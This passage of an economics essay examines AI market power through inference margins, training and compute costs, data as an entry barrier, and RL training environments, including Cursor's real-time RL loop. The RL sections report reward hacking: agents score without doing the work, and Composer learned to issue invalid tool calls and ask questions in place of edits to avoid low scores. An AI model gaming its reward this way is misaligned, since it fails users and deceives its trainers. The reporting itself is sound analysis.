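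Prices are no longer close to running costs, at least for the best models. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin on inference had risen from 38 per cent to more than 70 per cent, and later put it above 85 per cent for one model, according to R&D World. These are outsiders' estimates, and a gross margin is not a rent, because it has to pay for research, staff and the next model. Anthropic still made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. In Cournot's model, too, a high fixed cost requires a high margin.

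Customers can still switch models. The essay *Up the Stack* describes switching costs as low and models as relatively interchangeable, but expects developers to move into applications, where customers will find it harder to leave. The leaders in 2026 have more pricing power than in 2024 and more serious rivals than OpenAI had in 2023, so the market fits neither of Korinek and Vipra's snapshots.

### What developers spend now

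Forecasts of the cost of a single training run have mostly been too high. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure*, notes on a November 2024 talk by Korinek, extrapolates to $10 billion per model in 2026 and $1 trillion by 2030. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The cost had risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly doubling each year instead of tripling. The true figure may be higher, because the leading companies now publish little about their training.

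The final run is also a small part of the bill. Developers test ideas at small scale, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on computing power for research at three companies:

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
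| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Their final training runs cost about $32 million and $27 million, respectively. The breakdown of their spending is uncertain, and a single video model accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost.

The number of competitors depends more on the first column of figures than on the second. A firm at the front has to pay for the experiments that fail, so its F is the whole research budget. A follower can skip some of those experiments by reading papers, studying rivals' products or training on their outputs. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on research computing as MiniMax. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax did but Z.ai did not, so the figures for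 these three companies don't establish the pattern. The gap in total spending is much clearer. It suggests two markets, one for the best model at any moment, with a very high F, and one for models somewhat behind it, where many more firms can afford to compete.

Epoch AI's count of large models also suggests that a given level of training becomes common over time while the most expensive level stays rare. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch AI expected about thirty models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, but far fewer above any higher threshold.

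Total spending on computing power, which includes serving customers, has grown much faster than the cost of single runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, according to the same page.

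### Whether capability becomes a running cost

If an agent needs a lot of computing power each time someone uses it, the main cost of AI moves from training to use. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning (RL) leads to this shift. RL teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning, and somebody has to pay for the extra tokens each time.

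Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics competition. With 100 times more inference, the score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. With 100 times more reinforcement learning (RL), it rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The gain from RL was about half as large, so matching the gain from inference would take two successive 100-fold increases in RL, or 10,000 times more. Developers could afford increases this large at first because they had started from very little RL. Ord thinks such increases will soon be impractical, which leaves longer and more expensive reasoning as the main way to improve models.

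In the entry formula, this moves cost from F to c. In the earlier market with an F of 2,500, a single seller charges 50 above unit cost. If c rises by 20 and F falls to 100, a − c is 80 and there is room for seven firms, whose price is 30 above the old unit cost. Sellers become less concentrated, and in this example customers pay less. But neither competition nor giving the model away can now bring the price below the higher unit cost. That is why Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects fast growth in inference to make open-weight models somewhat less important. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he also predicted more unequal access, pointing to an OpenAI subscription that cost ten times as much as the existing one.

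Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimates the running cost. METR, which tests AI models, reports each agent's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord divided the cost of a task by its length to get an hourly rate. The agents' lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. The rates rose steeply near the limit of what each agent could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. If half the attempts at that length fail and a failure is worth nothing, each successful hour of o3's work costs $700.

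Ord's sample is small, and he suspects that METR's estimated prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. His finding that hourly costs rise with task length is therefore more convincing than any comparison of those costs with human wages.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes that the burden lasts. Ord looked at the best models when they were new, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability then falls quickly because smaller models catch up, developers learn to get the same answer with fewer tokens and chips improve. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After allowing for its higher price per token, the cost had fallen by about two thirds in eight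 months, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold each year overall. At those rates, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points, and better RL algorithms can make the slope much steeper. But Epoch AI concedes that cheap models trained on the outputs of better ones are often brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the real fall.

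The two arguments apply to different customers. Someone who wants a refund on a television needs only a good-enough agent, and can wait until one costs a few cents to use. A firm trying to find flaws in software before attackers do needs the best agent available now, and will need a new one next year. Epoch AI's evidence is strong for the first customer but weak for the second, whose costs may not fall at all. If most of the gains come from good-enough agents, they should spread within a year or two of each advance. If they come from staying ahead of competitors, the firms that can pay the highest running costs will keep much of them.

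So far, spending on AI has risen even as capability has become cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes this to usage growing faster than costs fall, which economists call the Jevons paradox. In an extreme case, the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Scarce chips and rented ones

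OpenAI and Anthropic have no large cloud business of their own and rent most of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. MiniMax rents all the computing power it uses for research. Renting does not remove the cost of a training run, but it lets a firm pay for a few months of a data centre instead of building one. The owner of the chips therefore need not be the one who profits from the model. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

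Plenty of computing power is also available outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips, weighted by power, at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Where many owners rent out chips at competitive prices, computing power is generic in Teece's sense, and having it gives nobody a lasting advantage.

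That condition weakened during 2026. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of the year, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand as outstripping supply. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Sacra reports that the company mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Higher rental prices move profit from developers to the owners and makers of chips. Korinek had suggested in his talk that the laboratories might capture little of the gain from very advanced AI while computing power earned large rents. At the time, Nvidia had 92 per cent of the chip market and a gross margin of 75 per cent.

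A shortage of computing power also favours the largest buyers, who can reserve capacity years ahead. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud service over ten years. A smaller firm that rents by the month has to take whatever capacity is left at the price offered.

New supply could ease this, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling about every nine months. But the computing power of the two biggest laboratories has been growing even faster. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 80 per cent in five years. Soon after that, their growth would be limited by how fast the world can make chips, but by then other firms would have little left to rent.

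## Data: how much is needed and who can exclude others from it

Anyone with enough money can rent chips if some are available, but data owners often refuse to sell at any price. They refuse even though one set of records can train any number of models and a seller keeps the data it sells. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the emergence and persistence of market power in AI will depend largely on whether firms can trade data with one another.

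Data keep new firms out, as companies and regulators often say they do, only if extra data keep improving the model, rivals can't get equivalent data, and the gap in accuracy is large enough to win customers. Some of these conditions can hold without the others. A bakery chain's sales records are private, for example, but if its forecasts stop improving after two years of sales, a new chain can match them with two years of its own records.

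### How fast extra data stop helping

In many tasks a model's error shrinks as a power of the number of examples it learns from:

error = k × n^(−β)

Here n is the number of examples, k is a constant and β sets how quickly error falls as n grows (it is unrelated to the β in Sutton's model). If a rival has a tenth of the leader's data, k cancels out and the rival's error is 10^β times the leader's. If the leader's fraud model misses 5 per cent of frauds, the rival's misses 10 per cent when β is 0.3 and 6.3 per cent when β is 0.1.

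| β | Error with a tenth of the data | Error with a hundredth | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times the leader's | 10 times | 4 times as much |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times as much |
| 0.1 | 1.26 times | 1.6 times | 1,024 times as much |

Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured exponents of about 0.3 for speech recognition and less than 0.1 for models that predict the next word. They also found that the formula holds only for a middle range of dataset sizes. A model with very few examples does little better than guessing, and with enough examples the error approaches a floor that more data cannot lower. In lending, for example, some error remains because records of past payments don't show that a borrower is about to lose their job.

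The floor can matter more than the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to the loss of DeepMind's language models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the data term nearly doubles, from 0.084 to 0.160, if the training data shrinks from 15 trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion. But the total loss rises only 4 per cent, from 1.86 to 1.93, because most of it is a floor of 1.69 that is the same for everyone. In a later re-analysis, Epoch AI researchers estimated a data exponent nearer 0.37, with the floor still much the largest term. Users can still notice a 4 per cent difference in loss, since the model gives the correct token about 7 per cent less probability on average.

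Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues studied Amazon's weekly forecasts of how much of each product it would sell in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019). They distinguished between having data on more products in a category (N) and having data on more weeks of a product's sales (T). Statistical theory suggested that the relative error would shrink in line with 1/√N + 1/√T. The time term, 1/√T, falls to 0.2 after 25 weeks, 0.1 after 100 weeks and 0.05 after 400 weeks, or almost eight years.

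In practice, Amazon's forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, though by less and less, while having more products in the category made essentially no difference, with a few exceptions. The forecasts also got better over the years for reasons unrelated to either, which Bajari and colleagues attribute to better models and hardware. A shop that sells only kettles may therefore be able to forecast demand well with a few years of kettle sales, without data on Amazon's whole catalogue. However, every category at Amazon benefits from the same software and engineers, so we can't tell from comparing them how well the kettle shop's own system would do. Bajari was also Amazon's chief economist, and Amazon had an interest in the result.

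In web search, the leader has far more data than its rivals. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta noted that Microsoft's Bing would need 17.5 years to collect the user data that Google collects in 13 months. Yet losing old data seems to do little harm to search results. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) found little evidence that results got worse when Yahoo cut the time it kept identifiable search logs from 13 months to 90 days and Bing cut its own from 18 months to six months.

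A search engine with less data does worse mainly on unusual searches. In *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2022) worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, keeping its algorithm fixed and varying the amount of past search data it could use. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, and most of the remaining gap came from less popular search terms. Even a small engine gets enough searches for the weather to learn which result people want, but it may never have received a search about a particular rare disease.

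*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if Bing had all of Google's data on searches and clicks, the share of its searches that led to a click would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, with only a small effect on its market share. Data therefore explain part of Google's lead, but probably a smaller part than the 17.5 years suggest. Google's payments to be the default search engine explain another part. In September 2025 Mehta nevertheless ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its index and user data, and Google appealed.

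Returns to data also diminish across the economy. In *The Missing Value of Data*, Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026) infer how much data firms have from how accurately they forecast their own revenue, and estimate that data is worth about 1.5 per cent of GDP. Each addition to a firm's data reduces its forecast errors by less than the one before.

### When a small gap decides who wins

Whether customers notice a less accurate model depends on how much its mistakes cost. Suppose a payments company charges a shop $3 to process a $100 payment, and fraud costs 10 cents per payment on average. If a rival's model lets through 1.26 times as much fraud, the extra fraud costs 2.6 cents per payment. The rival can easily offset that with a lower fee or better customer service.

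Lending works differently because borrowers can apply to several lenders. Among 100 applicants, ten of whom will default, lender A's model might identify eight of the ten and lender B's six of those eight. Neither rejects anyone who would repay. If B were the only lender, it would approve 94 people, of whom four, or 4.3 per cent, would default. With both in the market, the 90 good borrowers split evenly, as do the two bad ones that both models miss. The two bad borrowers that only A identifies both go to B. A then has one default among 46 loans, and B has three among 48, or 6.3 per cent. If B's interest rate covers losses of up to 5 per cent, competition from A turns its profit into a loss.

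A small advantage in model quality can be decisive when customers turned away by the better model end up with the worse one. It matters less when every supplier serves a random sample of customers. This is a reason to expect private data to be worth more in credit and insurance than in stock control.

Firms can use better predictions for more than winning customers. Asriyan and Kohlhas (2026), in *The Macroeconomics of Data*, document that American firms' expectations have become substantially more accurate since the early 2000s. More information makes firms more productive, but it also helps them price discriminate by charging each customer closer to the most that customer would pay, so the private return to data differs from the return to society. Eeckhout and Veldkamp, in *Data and Markups*, find that data can narrow or widen the gap between price and cost. Better predictions narrow it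 by reducing a firm's risk and widen it by encouraging the firm to invest and grow. The economist Alexandre de Cornière told PYMNTS, in *Economists Challenge the ‘Data Equals Power’ Narrative*, that firms can use data to serve customers better or to extract more value from them.

### Why firms hoard something they can share for free

Many users can share the same data record, whereas an hour of a chip's time can go to only one. Economists call goods that can be shared this way *nonrival*. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) points out that nonrivalry creates increasing returns. Suppose ten hospitals each have 1,000 scans of a rare tumour. If they pool the scans, each has 10,000, and at a β of 0.3 each hospital's error halves without any new scans.

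Firms may still hoard their data because they fear what Jones and Tonetti call creative destruction, in which a rival uses the data to replace them. Suppose a leader with 10,000 examples and an error of 5 per cent pools its data with a newcomer that has 1,000 examples and an error of 10 per cent. Both end up at about 4.9 per cent, so the newcomer halves its error while the leader gains a tenth of a percentage point and loses its advantage. The newcomer could offer to pay, but once the two products are equally good, competition lowers prices and the firms together earn less than the leader did before. Customers would gain the most from the deal, but they have no part in making it. Firms that don't compete can trade data more easily, which may be why a hospital will share scans with a drug company more readily than with a competing hospital.

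Jones and Tonetti propose giving consumers the property rights to their data. A patient could then sell or give the same records to two hospitals, since she has no reason to protect either from competition. In their model, consumers weigh their privacy against what they earn from their data, and the outcome is close to the best possible, whereas firms that own the data may respect privacy too little. European payments law is already somewhat similar, since banks must let customers share their account data with other licensed companies.

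*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that treating users' data as their property would make data scarcer, worsen platforms and raise costs for new firms, and that ordinary antitrust law can deal with abuses. Its disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is mostly about transaction costs. In their model, consumers can sell their data widely with little trouble, but a real person's records are usually worth too little to justify reading a contract.

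A firm that does sell data also has trouble keeping its price up, because data are worth less to each buyer when more of its rivals have them. After selling to one firm, the seller still has an incentive to sell to the next, so buyers expect this and pay less from the start. *Data Sales and Data Dilution*, by Liu, Ma and Veldkamp, shows that this weakens even a monopolist's market power. Subscriptions restore that power because subscribers can stop paying if the seller sells to too many of their rivals. The paper also finds that consumers are better off with subscriptions, since the seller has a reason to keep investing in quality.

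### Cheaper computing and easier access to processed data

Owning records is not much use to a firm that can't analyse them. *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?* (Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes, 2026) models firms that use AI to turn raw data into knowledge. In the model, a firm with too little AI suffers from "informational entropy", meaning that extra raw data overload it and leave it worse off.

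As an invented example, suppose a firm gains one unit of knowledge from each record it can process and loses 0.2 units from each one it can't, because the excess records get in the way. Both firms below can process 50 records at first, and then cheaper computing raises the limit to 100.

| | Records held | Knowledge at a limit of 50 | Knowledge at a limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-rich firm | 200 | 20 | 80 |
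| Data-poor firm | 60 | 48 | 60 |

The model's first prediction is that better AI and cheaper computing help data-rich firms most, so the data-rich firm overtakes its rival despite starting behind. The second is that access to processed data can substitute for computing power. For example, a data-poor firm that can buy a ready-made credit score doesn't need thousands of loan histories or the computers to analyse them, so concentration falls.

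Mihet and colleagues tested these predictions on data from 2000 to 2023, using two events that individual firms did not control. In 2006 Amazon Web Services began renting out storage and computing power over the internet, so firms no longer had to buy their own servers. The transformer appeared in 2017 and later made it much easier to extract information from text. As predicted, cheaper computing increased the advantage of firms with a lot of data, and access to processed data narrowed the gap between firms advanced in AI and other firms.

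Both events reached every firm at once, so the test has to compare different kinds of firm. Anything else that favoured data-rich firms after 2006, such as the spread of smartphones, could look like an effect of cheaper computing. The working-paper version, Mihet, Gomes and Rishabh (2025), *Is It AI or Data That Drives Firm Growth?*, presented the same findings as being about growth. A firm can grow quickly without being able to raise its prices, so the evidence is stronger on which firms grow than on which earn a rent.

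Cheaper chips let more firms train models, but this doesn't always spread the gains from AI. Where the important records are private, the firms that already hold them gain most.

### Private records for analytics

Analytics comes closest to meeting all three conditions for a barrier. A lender's loan histories and a payments company's transactions are private, a firm can't collect them without first having the customers, and in lending a small gap in accuracy can be decisive. But new firms can sometimes buy a substitute for this data. Credit bureaus pool many lenders' repayment records, so a small bank can start with a score based on far more loans than it has made.

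Copyright may also prevent a new firm from learning from an established firm's published work. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search tool using the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw database. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that this was not fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. One reason was that the tool competed directly with Westlaw. Ross appealed.

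### Public text and licensed data for generative models

Generative models start from material that nearly anyone can get. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, gives away copies of billions of web pages. In 2024 the company Hugging Face released FineWeb, a filtered set of about 15 trillion tokens from these pages, roughly as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* also notes that many leading models were trained on public data. By Mihet and colleagues' reasoning, the finished model is itself a kind of processed data, since a small firm that pays for access benefits from all that text without analysing it.

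A free dataset may be worse than a leading developer's dataset of the same size, because the leading developers keep their filtering methods secret. They may also have material that others lack. Radsch (2026) argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* that the largest technology companies get their advantage from combining layers of data across several markets, rather than from any one dataset. The layers include data from a company's own users, licensed data, data extracted from others and synthetic data generated by models. Google, for example, owns YouTube, whose terms forbid others from downloading its videos in bulk. Such terms do not always keep others out. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4.

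Website owners have also begun to close off the public web. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used training set, and found that within a year owners had fully restricted at least 28 per cent of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. A developer that copied those pages earlier still has them, so the restrictions mostly affect newcomers.

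Some owners charge for access instead. According to Reuters, Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, and OpenAI signed its own deal with Reddit a few months later. Neither deal was exclusive, so the data spread, but only among firms that could pay. Licences are therefore another fixed cost, and it is a heavier burden for firms behind the leaders. A fee of $60 million is about 0.1 per cent of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing power in 2026, but more than 40 per cent of a year's spending on research computing at MiniMax.

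American courts have so far kept books available as training data. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could legally buy printed books, scan them and train on the text, but not build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. At $20 a copy, buying the same books would have cost about $10 million, which a fairly small developer could afford. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the plaintiffs had shown little evidence of lost sales. He added that in many circumstances developers would need permission, so other courts could still require licenses that only rich firms can afford.

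Developers also need a steady supply of new material. In the theoretical model of *Market Design for AI* (2026), data lose value as they age, so a developer can't rely on the data it already has. Many creators now write with AI tools, which makes their work more alike and less informative. A standard result in statistics is that if every pair of sources has a correlation of 0.1, even an infinite number of them carries no more information about an average than ten independent ones. Original work should therefore become more valuable as AI-written text multiplies.

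*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) distinguishes five units in which people could trade data: the token, the record, the dataset, the corpus and the stream. Because data go out of date, the stream is the most useful of these to own, and Liu and colleagues' theory suggests that it also gives a seller the most power. A news publisher, for example, can still withhold new articles from a buyer that already has its old ones.

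Writers and publishers have much less power over the existing stock. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that a publisher that withdrew 1 per cent of a 15-trillion-token training set would raise the model's loss by about 0.01 per cent. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that producers of information negotiate as a group, which would require some protection from antitrust law. But even if they withdrew half the text, the loss would rise by only about 1 per cent, so their bargaining power would have to come from new material and from facts that appear nowhere else. If they succeeded, more of the gains would go to writers, but data would cost more, which could leave fewer developers able to compete.

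## Learning from deployment: reinforcement-learning agents

Unlike loan records and web pages, the experience that trains an RL agent doesn't exist until a developer creates it, either by building practice tasks or by releasing the agent and recording how customers respond to its work. Any developer with enough money can buy practice tasks, but learning from use requires customers. New firms can therefore pay to catch up if most of an agent's skill comes from practice tasks, but firms that already have customers will keep improving faster if most of it comes from use.

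### How a score changes an agent

In each round of training, the agent makes many separate attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm updates the agent's weights. SemiAnalysis describes the most common open method, group-relative policy optimisation, which compares attempts at the same task with one another. Suppose an agent tries eight times to fix a bug and succeeds twice, with each pass scoring one and each failure zero. The algorithm subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each attempt's score, which leaves 0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure. It then adjusts the weights to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely and the actions in the failed attempts less likely.

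If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the developer has paid for computing power that taught the agent nothing. Tasks therefore have to be hard but possible. For Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use RL environments, and several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73 per cent (1 − 0.98⁶⁴). One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the agent passes it about 70 per cent of the time. Tasks become too easy as the agent improves, so the developer has to keep finding harder ones.

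### Practice tasks for sale

An environment can be a copy of a program's code with a bug in it, or a replica of a website such as Airbnb, where the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates. According to Barber and Denain, a simple website replica costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. One replica can support hundreds of tasks. Each task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though a few very complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A buyer who wants exclusive access pays four to five times as much.

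The computing power to train on a task can cost more than the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, the founders of the start-up Mechanize, estimated the amount in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025). They assumed that an attempt would soon take 500,000 tokens, that a token is worth what xAI charged for its Grok 4 model, and that the agent tries each task 64 times:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480

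A developer uses the same task in several training runs. With five uses, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues concluded that buying a poor $100 task to save money makes little sense, and predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task.

Mechanize builds and sells such tasks, so it benefits if laboratories believe this. The inputs are also high. Attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens when Erdil and colleagues wrote, which gives $480 for all five uses. The $15 is a selling price, and if running the model costs 30 per cent of that, the $2,400 falls to $720. The $2,400 figure is right only if chips are so scarce that the developer could have sold the same computing power to customers. Even $720 is more than many tasks cost, so the general point still holds.

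A set of 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each costs $10 million, and training on them costs another $24 million at Mechanize's figure. A developer the size of MiniMax could afford this. Tasks, like other data, are nonrival, so a vendor can sell the same ones to several laboratories. Exclusivity costs four or five times the normal price, which suggests that vendors otherwise expect to find about that many customers. An exclusive contract covers only one set of tasks, and a rival can pay someone else to build similar ones.

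Vendors sell to many laboratories. Mercor, one of the largest, organises lawyers, doctors and other experts to write tasks and judge answers, and sells to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and newer laboratories such as Thinking Machines Lab. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, an environment builder, according to Riley's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, some of which also sell them RL environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

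The vendors don't seem to earn large rents. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, but it pays about two thirds of its revenue to its experts. Its gross margin was 33 per cent in the second quarter, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, which summarises reporting by The Information. Model developers brought in 91 per cent of the revenue, so a few large customers could hurt Mercor badly by doing the work themselves. Barber and Denain heard that laboratories were bringing more of this work in-house, partly to avoid paying vendors' margins and partly to keep their training priorities secret.

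Money alone does not guarantee good tasks. The interviewees' main worry was *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the job, for example by finding the corrected code in a later version of the program. Builders have to revise a grader many times to prevent this, and one laboratory researcher described many website replicas on the market as buggy and useless. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that model developers in China have begun measuring how much purchased data improve their models and blacklisting suppliers whose data are a mess. A developer that knows how to check a grader therefore gets more from the same budget, and this skill is harder to buy than the tasks.

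### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor is a program in which software engineers write code with the help of an agent. Its maker, Anysphere, trains its own model for the agent, called Composer, partly on what users do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. Users work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor records how they respond to it.
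2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the weights.
4. Cursor tests the new version to check that it has not become worse, and then releases it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because training works best on data from the version that Cursor is training. Data from older versions make it easier to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps. User responses are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

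Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. If these are relative changes, an agent whose edits had stayed 80 per cent of the time would improve to about 82 per cent.

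These gains are small, so a firm needs many users to detect them. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a change of size d in a rate p takes about 16p(1 − p)/d² observations of each version. For a rise from 80 to 81.8 per cent, that is nearly 8,000 edits per version, or 16,000 in all. A product with a million edits a day collects them in 23 minutes, while one with 500 a day needs a month. The larger product could therefore test many changes in the time the smaller one takes to test one. But a start-up with a few thousand active users could still collect enough edits to run the loop.

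Training on real use did not prevent reward hacking. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because they could never earn a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made. Code it did not write could not lower its score, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

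Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to detect in real use, because people trying to finish their work notice when an agent has not helped. The second case only partly supports this, because Cursor discovered the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. A firm that relied only on users' reactions might have missed it.

### An entrant without its own pre-training

Cursor built Composer 2 from an existing model. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), it compared several and chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor continued the pre-training, mostly on code, and then used RL on programming tasks in environments that imitate its own product. Composer 2 scored 73.7 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing in several programming languages.

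Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from the same Kimi model and scored 79.8 per cent. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that it matched those two leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On Cursor's own benchmark it cost less than a dollar per task, compared with up to $11 for its rivals. Cursor based that benchmark on its own engineers' work, which may favour its model, but the public test also suggests that the model is competitive. An entrant with customers but no pre-trained model of its own could therefore compete with the leading models in programming. This route was still expensive, since the further training and RL took 85 per cent of the computing budget.

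Users' feedback may have contributed less to this than the five-hour loop suggests. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor credits harder practice tasks, better training methods and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 had. For one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to put it back. A rival could build such tasks too. Customers helped less directly, by showing Cursor what kinds of tasks Composer should practise. Requests in Cursor's benchmark have a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, and they call for much larger changes to the code. A laboratory that had never watched engineers at work might train its agent on tasks that were too neatly described.

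SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. SpaceX had praised Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers", as WTOP reported in *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). Cursor got access to what it calls the largest fleet of graphics chips in the world. The two companies released Grok 4.6, which they developed together, shortly before the deal closed, and later trained Grok 4.7 together on a new, larger base model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes training on built tasks and model-generated data and does not mention user feedback.

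Cursor also lost a supplier because of the sale. OpenAI decided to end Cursor's direct access to its models on 12 November 2026, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), though engineers could still use supported models through their own OpenAI accounts. IDC, a market research firm, thinks OpenAI feared that its models' answers would help to train Grok. Anthropic continued to supply Cursor.

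In Teece's terms, Cursor owned one scarce asset, its users, and lacked another, computing power. It reached the frontier by using someone else's model and then joined a company that had the chips. The purchase price shows that the users were worth a great deal to SpaceX, but it also covered Cursor's brand, staff and revenue, so we can infer little from it about the value of the feedback alone.

### Learning about one customer and learning about all of them

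Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, distinguish two ways a product can improve with use. In *across-user learning*, data from one customer improve the product for everyone, as when each driver's position helps Google Maps predict traffic. In *within-user learning*, the data improve the product only for the customer they came from, as when a smart thermostat adjusts to one household's habits. Cursor learns across users when it updates the weights they all share. An agent that remembers how one company likes its reports is learning within a user.

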